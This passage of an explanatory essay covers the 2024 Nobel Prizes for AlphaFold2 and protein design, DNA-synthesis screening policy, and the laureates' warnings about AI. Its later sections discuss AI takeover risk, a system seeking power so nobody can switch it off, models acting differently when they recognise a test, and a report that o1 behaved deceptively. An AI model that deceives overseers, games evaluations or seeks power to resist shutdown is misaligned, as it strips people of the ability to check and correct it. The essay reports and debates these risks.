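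Five sequences are weak evidence, because two related species could have inherited both changes by accident. AlphaFold2's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves only slightly beyond about 100. Positions 2 and 9 may also change together without touching each other if both touch position 5. Researchers had known about linked mutations since the early 1990s, but their methods could not distinguish direct links from indirect ones. Once they learned to separate the two and added neural networks, the share of predicted contacts that were correct rose above 45% in 2016 and to about 70% in 2018.

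The first AlphaFold treated the task like image recognition. It turned the alignment into a map of likely distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fit the map. For AlphaFold2, DeepMind replaced that design with a network built around attention, as in a language model.

The Evoformer, the first half of the new network, works on two tables at once. One is the alignment, and the other stores the network's current information about how each pair of positions in the chain relates in space. In each of 48 blocks, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table influences which parts of the alignment get attention next. A hint that two positions touch can therefore change how the network processes mutations elsewhere.

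The pair table also has to describe a structure that could physically exist. If position 2 is 5 Å from position 5, and position 5 is 6 Å from position 9, then positions 2 and 9 can't be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore treats each pair as one side of a triangle and uses the other two sides to correct it. This steers the network towards consistent distances without anyone programming them in.

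The second half, the structure module, produces the shape. It represents each amino acid's piece of the backbone as a small rigid triangle. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them into place. At this stage it can ignore the links between them, so it can adjust every part at once without each change moving the rest of the protein. It then sets the angles of the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone. The program runs the whole process four times, feeding each result into the next run.

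Jumper and colleagues looked at the network's intermediate shapes to see how its predictions developed. The network had the right structure for one bacterial protein within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the pieces of a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 almost to the end.

The output gives coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. A protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip, not counting the database search.

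The team used backpropagation to train the network to reproduce measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. They also trained it to fill in letters hidden in the alignments. After a first round of training, the team used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably.

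It is less clear what the network learned. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry argues that it can't just be matching patterns, since the possible shapes vastly outnumber the known ones, and that it has probably learned something close to the energy of different arrangements of atoms. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't prove it, because a program could also reach new shapes by combining familiar pieces, which is roughly how David Baker's software worked twenty years earlier.

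### Baker's half of the prize

Baker worked on the reverse problem of choosing a shape and finding a sequence that folds into it. In 1997 Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo designed a new sequence by computer for a small natural shape of 28 amino acids, but they kept the backbone fixed, and their method could handle only short chains. Baker's program Rosetta, first published in 1999, assembled short fragments taken from unrelated known proteins. It made random changes, scored each result by its estimated energy, and could adjust the sequence and the backbone together. In 2003 Baker's group used it to design Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had found in nature and a sequence unlike any in the databases. They made the protein, and its X-ray structure matched the design down to the side chains.

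Top7 had no useful function, and designing proteins that perform a function has been harder than designing ones that fold. The enzymes the group designed in 2008 were slow compared with natural ones until laboratory evolution improved them. The group had more success designing proteins that bind a chosen molecule, and it has also made sensors and virus-like particles. Its institute, the Institute for Protein Design, contributed to the COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione. The institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the vaccine as the first computationally designed protein medicine.

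People could design proteins 17 years before they could predict their structures well. According to the committee, this is because designers choose regular shapes, whereas a natural sequence may fold into an irregular one. Baker's group also competed at prediction, and in 2020 it came second, with a total score of 92.1 to AlphaFold2's 244.0, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The group soon built a similar network, RoseTTAFold.

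### Limits and objections

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, so saying that it solved protein folding claims too much. The committee treats these as separate problems, and Jumper had earlier worked on the folding process. He co-authored a 2010 study, led by David Shaw, that simulated every atom of several small proteins as they folded. The simulations reached the right shapes, but running them on larger proteins took too much computing power to be practical.

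Many proteins also have floppy stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold2 gives coordinates for them anyway, so users have to notice the low confidence scores that *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* describes for such regions. A low score does not show whether the region is floppy or the program has failed. AlphaFold2 also has difficulty with proteins that switch between shapes, because its training favoured the one structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. It is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, was designed partly to address this weakness, and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules.

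The program would not exist without other people's measurements. Hassabis said in his lecture that DeepMind had started from about 170,000 public protein structures, the product of decades of work. The program also relied on sequence databases. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in the environment, the average score fell by 6.1 points, and the scores for a few proteins fell by more than 20. Every other group had the same archive, so this reliance does not make the achievement smaller. But few fields have an archive like it, which limits what one can infer about the rest of science.

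The award came four years after the contest result, which Physics Today called unusually recent for a Nobel Prize. A long wait lets a committee see whether a discovery holds up. Four years seems enough here, since there had been a blind test, the code was public, and many biologists had checked predictions against their own data. Mowshowitz thought the award "obviously worthy" and was content for the committee to move quickly given the pace of AI.

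The unease about honouring a company's project is harder to dismiss. Two of the three winners worked for Google, whose resources few universities can match, and they were two of 34 authors on the 2021 paper. But computing power alone doesn't explain the result. Training took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, not counting the earlier experiments. DeepMind also gave away the code and the predictions. The committee thought publishing the code had contributed decisively to AlphaFold2's impact, and its publication makes AlphaFold2 a much better case for rewarding corporate research than a secret system would have been.

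### Promises about dangerous proteins

Tools for designing useful proteins might also help people design harmful ones. Baker's institute held a meeting about this in October 2023, and in March 2024, seven months before the prize, he and more than 100 other senior scientists published voluntary commitments. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* quotes their promise to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm". They also promised to report worrying research practices and to keep their work open unless a system posed serious unresolved risks. More than 170 scientists eventually signed.

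DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had its own AI principles and had consulted widely before releasing AlphaFold. Hassabis later said it had consulted more than 30 biosecurity and bioethics experts.

In their most concrete promise, the signers agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. Screening these orders gives society a way to intervene that doesn't depend on controlling software, which people can copy.

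That promise has since partly become government policy. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) traces how screening moved from voluntary practice towards law in the United States, with support from both parties and the industry, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. In June 2026 scientists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). On 5 November the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.

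The policy covers only federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to cover the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. The same report cites a warning from the US standards agency that current screening could miss some new sequences designed by AI, though it adds that many such designs may not work. Little besides their own word and their colleagues' disapproval holds the 2024 signers to their other promises.

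### AI in science by the end of 2026

More than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2 by the time of the award, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). Many biologists now routinely start by looking up a predicted structure. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* has grown to more than 260 million structures, and in September 2026 it added thousands of predicted pairings of viral proteins to help researchers prepare for pandemics.

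Medicines designed with AI are taking longer to arrive. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design them, and in his Nobel lecture he spoke of cutting drug discovery from years to months. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. The system is proprietary, unlike AlphaFold2. In November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and good results from laboratory-stage work on cancer and immune disease, but it was still moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials". AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025 and now aims for the end of 2026. *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress* (Lazzaro, 2024)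 reported in the week of the prizes that several AI-discovered drugs from other companies had already reached early trials.

Writing about the prizes in AI #85, Mowshowitz predicted that AI would be central to more and more of scientific progress. The committee had just called AlphaFold2 "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence", so he had few past examples on which to base the prediction.

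The forecast has since held up in mathematics, which was a severe test. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Both proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line. These systems found arguments that had eluded specialists, which brings them closer to the "AI scientists" that Hassabis told a journalist he dreamed of in 2014 than AlphaFold2, which answered one kind of question very well.

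His Nobel lecture also helps explain why mathematics moved faster than medicine. Hassabis listed three features of a problem that suits AI: a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein prediction had all three, thanks to CASP and the Protein Data Bank. In mathematics, proof-checking software provides the measure of success and can reject a bad argument almost at once. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean existed the next day. Drug designers can use AI to propose molecules just as quickly, but they still need years of trials to find out whether one helps patients.

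## What the laureates said about the dangers of AI

Geoffrey Hinton learned of his prize in California at about two in the morning on 8 October 2024, and spent part of the day warning people about the technology he had won it for. He spoke publicly three times that day, first in a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize website, then by phone at the academy's press conference in Stockholm, and later at the University of Toronto's online press conference.

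### Hinton's three conversations on 8 October

Adam Smith asked Hinton in the telephone interview, published as Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), what would allay the fears that he and others had expressed. Hinton said that with climate change, everybody knows people need to stop burning carbon, and the obstacles are a lack of political will and companies that make big profits. He had no comparable solution for AI. He thought people had a few years to work out whether they could keep control, and he wanted governments to force the big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that OpenAI and others "can't just put safety research on the back burner". The contrast is less sharp than he made it sound, because forcing companies to spend money also takes political will.

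Smith suggested a precedent in the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Hinton admired the biologists for reaching agreement and thought they were a good model, but he expected agreement on AI to be much harder because AI has so many more practical uses.

At the academy's press conference, Hinton compared AI's likely influence on society to that of the industrial revolution. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) reported that he also distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt about something a person knew was wrong, and regret about something the person would do again in the same circumstances but which may turn out badly. Hinton felt only the second. But in December he told an interviewer in Stockholm that he had always assumed machines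 smarter than people were a long way off, and that he wished he had thought sooner about what would happen when they arrived.

Hinton made the week's most quoted remark at the Toronto press conference, where he thanked his students and said he was "particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman". He meant Ilya Sutskever, who had voted with the OpenAI board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Asked to elaborate, Hinton said that OpenAI had set out to develop AI more capable than people and make sure it was safe, but that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* quoted an OpenAI statement that the company was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and served hundreds of millions of people safely each week. The statement did not address Hinton's complaint about the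 company's priorities. About an hour after the press conference, Sutskever attended a party for Hinton on Google's campus.

Hinton's complaint has some support, including the rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, but it is a weak explanation of the firing. Sutskever soon regretted his part in it, and when his testimony became public two years later, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 141 Give Us the Money* that attempts to blame the affair on AI safety had been "almost entirely scapegoating". Hinton may be right about Altman even if Sutskever, the student he was proud of, had other reasons for his part in the firing.

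### Would people be able to control a more intelligent machine?

Hinton's case for worrying about control, put together from the Toronto press conference and his later interviews, has three premises:

1. AI may well become more intelligent than people within about 20 years.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that people could control such an AI.

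He concluded that people might lose control and that research on how to prevent it was urgent.

In Toronto, Hinton attributed the 20-year estimate to "quite a few good researchers" (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud…*). He gave his own guess in December (Nobel Prize, 2024, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). A year earlier, he had thought there was a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years. Since a year had passed, he revised the range to four to 19 years.

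Part of Hinton's reason is that digital networks share knowledge so well. A thousand copies of one network can each study different material and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains from what the others learned. This works because the copies are identical. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words. Hinton said this had convinced him that digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence than us", in a question session reported in University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*. This is a good reason to think machines can overtake people, but it doesn't show when that might happen.

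Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought Hinton greatly overrated language models. He told the Wall Street Journal a few days after the prize that a house cat was ahead of them because it understands the physical world, remembers and can plan. Disconnect (2024), a technology newsletter, compared Hinton to the people who attributed human qualities to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and expressed concern that his warnings would distract from harm that AI was already doing. Even Demis Hassabis said at his press conference that AI could not yet ask a scientific question or develop a hypothesis, and "just sort of analyses data right now" (Axios, *AI gets its Nobel moment*, 2024).

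Much of this is now out of date. AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove, so they can evidently reason and plan, at least in mathematics, and Hinton's estimate looks more cautious now than it did in 2024. The proofs don't test LeCun's point about the physical world. But a machine that could outthink people at programming, persuasion and science could be very hard to control even if it understood the physical world less well than a cat does.

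The premise about control is more doubtful. Hinton could think of only one good exception to his rule, a baby controlling its mother, and he said it had taken a lot of evolution to produce that. LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals compete for dominance because evolution favored it, and that AI has no such history. LeCun has also often said that the people who most want power are not usually the cleverest.

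A system could also seek power as a means to other goals, because it will do better at almost any long task if nobody switches it off and it has more money and computers. Mowshowitz argued in AI #85 that people left to themselves could build a second superintelligence, so the first would seek enough leverage to stop them. LeCun's argument does not rule this out, but whether a real system would reason this way depends on how its makers train it and what they ask it to do.

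Human examples are weak evidence either way. A president can give orders to brilliant physicists, but the difference in intelligence is small and the president can rely on laws, salaries and police. There is also no known example of a species designing a more intelligent one from scratch, which is the case that matters. Hinton's rule is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

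Hinton's example of a baby and its mother may be more useful than he first made it. A baby gets its way because its mother cares about it, not because it can outwit or overpower her, which suggests trying to build AI that cares about people instead of AI that people can overpower. Hinton has since moved in this direction. A CEOInterviews profile compiled from his public appearances describes him as more optimistic than a year or two earlier that people could design AI systems that "care about us".

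Hinton disagreed with people who think AI will be easy to control because engineers can build it to obey. He said that engineers write only the procedure by which a network learns. What it learns comes from the data, and nobody programs that part or knows exactly how it will work. He therefore compared making a network behave well to bringing up a child, whom parents can reward and punish but influence most by example. He complained that companies train chatbots on everything they can find, including "the diaries of serial killers", which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

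LeCun wants to build a different kind of system, one that can act only to achieve the objectives people give it and only within built-in guardrails. If it worked, this would address Hinton's concern. But the guardrails would have to hold in situations nobody had foreseen, against a system smarter than the people who wrote them. The most capable models of 2026 are also still networks that learn from huge amounts of data.

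Hinton said it is easier to test for discrimination in machines than in people, because researchers can freeze a model's weights and test it as often as they like, while people who know they are being observed change their behaviour. He called this the Volkswagen effect, after the cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. Testing frozen models ought to help with control too, but a frozen model can also respond differently when something looks like a test. The *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) from MIRI, a research institute that has warned about superintelligence for many years, noted that outside testers had received OpenAI's o1 model only a week before its release, and that one of them, Apollo Research, had found that it acted deceptively in some situations.

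The claim that nobody has a reliable method of control is the best supported of the three. It is also modest, because it allows that people may yet find one. Hinton said in the December interview that anybody who thinks everything will be fine is crazy, and so is anybody who thinks a takeover is inevitable. In 2025 he put the risk that AI eventually takes control at 10 to 20%, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. That figure is a judgment, because his premises are a good argument for research but don't imply any particular probability.

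### Hopfield's worry about hidden behaviour

John Hopfield, then 91, spoke to a packed room at Princeton by video from a cottage in England. Aguirre (2024) pointed out in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* that Hopfield had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so his concern was not new. It differed from Hinton's, and it doesn't require a machine to be more intelligent than people.

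GeneOnline quoted Hopfield as saying that a large and complex enough system can behave in ways that "you can't possibly intuit" from its smallest parts. Someone who understands every part may therefore miss an unwanted behaviour that appears only when all the parts interact. His example was ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is ordinary water whose molecules lock together in a new way, making it solid at room temperature. In the novel, a scientist devises it to help soldiers cross mud, but it freezes any water it touches. Eventually the oceans freeze, which no one could have foreseen by studying a single water molecule.

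Hopfield's own network is a simpler example. He chose its rules and could read every weight, yet it still settles into blended memories that nobody stored. Such surprises can be explained, though, and physicists later calculated when the network's recall would fail. Hopfield wanted that kind of understanding for modern AI. According to CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024), he called the present lack of it "very, very unnerving" and said the field essentially needs it.

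David Baker was much less troubled. In Nobel Prize's *David Baker* (2024), Smith asked him whether it mattered that programs now predict protein structures without anyone understanding the rules they use. Baker said that for most uses it didn't really matter how the answer was reached. He said people solve problems every day with their brains, which they don't understand either, and feel little anxiety about it.

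Baker seems right about proteins, because a laboratory can measure a structure and compare it with the prediction. Hopfield's worry applies more to systems that act in the world, where nobody can check every situation in advance and some mistakes are hard to undo. People also have thousands of years of experience with how brains go wrong. Baker had already helped organise voluntary commitments on dangerous proteins, but he did not discuss the dangers of AI in general in that interview. John Jumper's telephone interview, as summarised in Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024), was about AI in science and its benefits for health.

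### Hassabis and the problem of racing

Hassabis runs one of the companies that Hinton wanted governments to compel. At his press conference on 9 October, he called AI a "dual-purpose" technology that could do enormous good but that "bad actors" could also use for harm (Marshall, 2024, *AI in wrong hands could be 'used for harm', warns Sir Demis*). He did not think current systems were dangerous, but that might change as they approached human-level intelligence, so he wanted research on the risks to start "in a really big way" before then. The Guardian's *Demis Hassabis* described him as wanting people to take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis. This is compatible with Hinton's own climate comparison, which was about whether anyone knows the remedy.

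On 7 December Hassabis and Hinton appeared together before reporters in Stockholm. Hassabis asked for "fast and nimble regulations", according to Dawn (2024). He advised governments to start from existing rules in areas such as health care and transport, watch how the technology developed and adapt quickly. Governor Newsom had preferred a similar approach when he vetoed SB 1047, and Mowshowitz's objection to the veto applies here too.

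By February 2025 Hassabis was talking more about competition. At an international AI summit in Paris, he told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe, and that rules would work only if most countries agreed to them. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement. Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, and said that their record on climate "doesn't bode well". He also worried about open models and asked how anyone could stop bad actors from using general-purpose technology for harm, though he described Google as a great supporter of open source.

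Hassabis's argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI. If only an international agreement can slow the race, no single laboratory has to slow down first. He may still be right about the incentives, but his company's conduct is better evidence of its priorities than his interviews are, and independent graders have so far found its safety commitments mediocre.

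### What a Nobel Prize adds to an argument

When Smith asked whether the prize would make a difference, Hinton said he hoped it would make him more credible when he says that language models "really do understand what they're saying". Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky argue that these models don't process language as people do at all. Hinton thought the models' success with language had already refuted that view.

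The physics committee honoured Hinton's work on neural networks without assessing whether chatbots understand language or whether people could control a superintelligence. His expertise is relevant to parts of the argument, such as how a network learns things that nobody programmed into it, but much less relevant to how governments and companies will behave. LeCun and Bengio won the Turing Award for the same body of work and disagree with each other about the danger, so the prizes can't settle who is right.

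In AI #85, Mowshowitz asked readers, "in vain" as he admitted, not to say "Nobel Prize winner" every time they mentioned Hinton, and not to rely on Hinton's authority except against people who were themselves arguing from authority or the lack of it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* made much the same exception, writing that pointing to Hinton is not a very rational argument, but neither is dismissing the risk of extinction because only odd people believe in it.

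On the day of the physics prize, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Congratulates AI Safety Advocate on Winning the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024) used the news to publicise a list of Hinton's policy requests, including a registry of large AI systems. Two days later, Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, called for "meaningful accountability and oversight". In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed the statement, and the list of signatories identified him as a Nobel laureate.

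Hinton's Nobel title is also attached to claims with less support. A later interview was headlined "Nobel Prize Winner Geoff Hinton: AI Is Already Conscious", according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*. The Nobel committees in Stockholm have not offered an opinion on consciousness. In June 2025, Hinton argued that language models are quite close to people in this respect. Nick Frosst, who shared the stage with him, replied that they were "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", and joked about how hard it is to contradict a Nobel laureate in public, according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

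### Hinton's requests and the record by December 2026

At the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024, Hinton asked governments for "urgent and forceful attention" to harmful uses of AI such as mass surveillance and new weapons (Hemmadi, 2024, *Smarter-than-human digital beings 'no longer science fiction,' Hinton says in Nobel speech*). Governments have since given AI much of the attention he asked for. In September 2026, heads of state issued a joint call for control of the most advanced AI models, and leaders at the United Nations urged countries to rein in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre's institute welcomed the UN speeches but said practical solutions were needed.

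In Stockholm, Hinton complained that governments would not regulate their own use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a person in control. Nearly two years later, ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin. Hinton also called it "crazy" to release the weights of large models, because people can retrain the models for cyberattacks or for designing viruses. Developers have continued to release the weights of such models.

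The United States moved away from a registry in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had required developers to tell the government when they trained the very largest models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law requires companies to spend a set share of their resources on safety research.

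Hinton's main request, as he put it in Toronto, was for many of the best young researchers to work on safety and for governments to force large companies to provide the computing power they need (University of Toronto, *In his words*, 2024). Some companies have voluntarily done more. Anthropic considered a pause in June 2026, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a company can reverse a voluntary measure at any time, as the largest ones had already done with some of their safety commitments.

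In 2025 Hinton suggested that companies devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. CBS News asked the laboratories he had criticised how much they were using for this. They all said safety was important, but none gave a figure.
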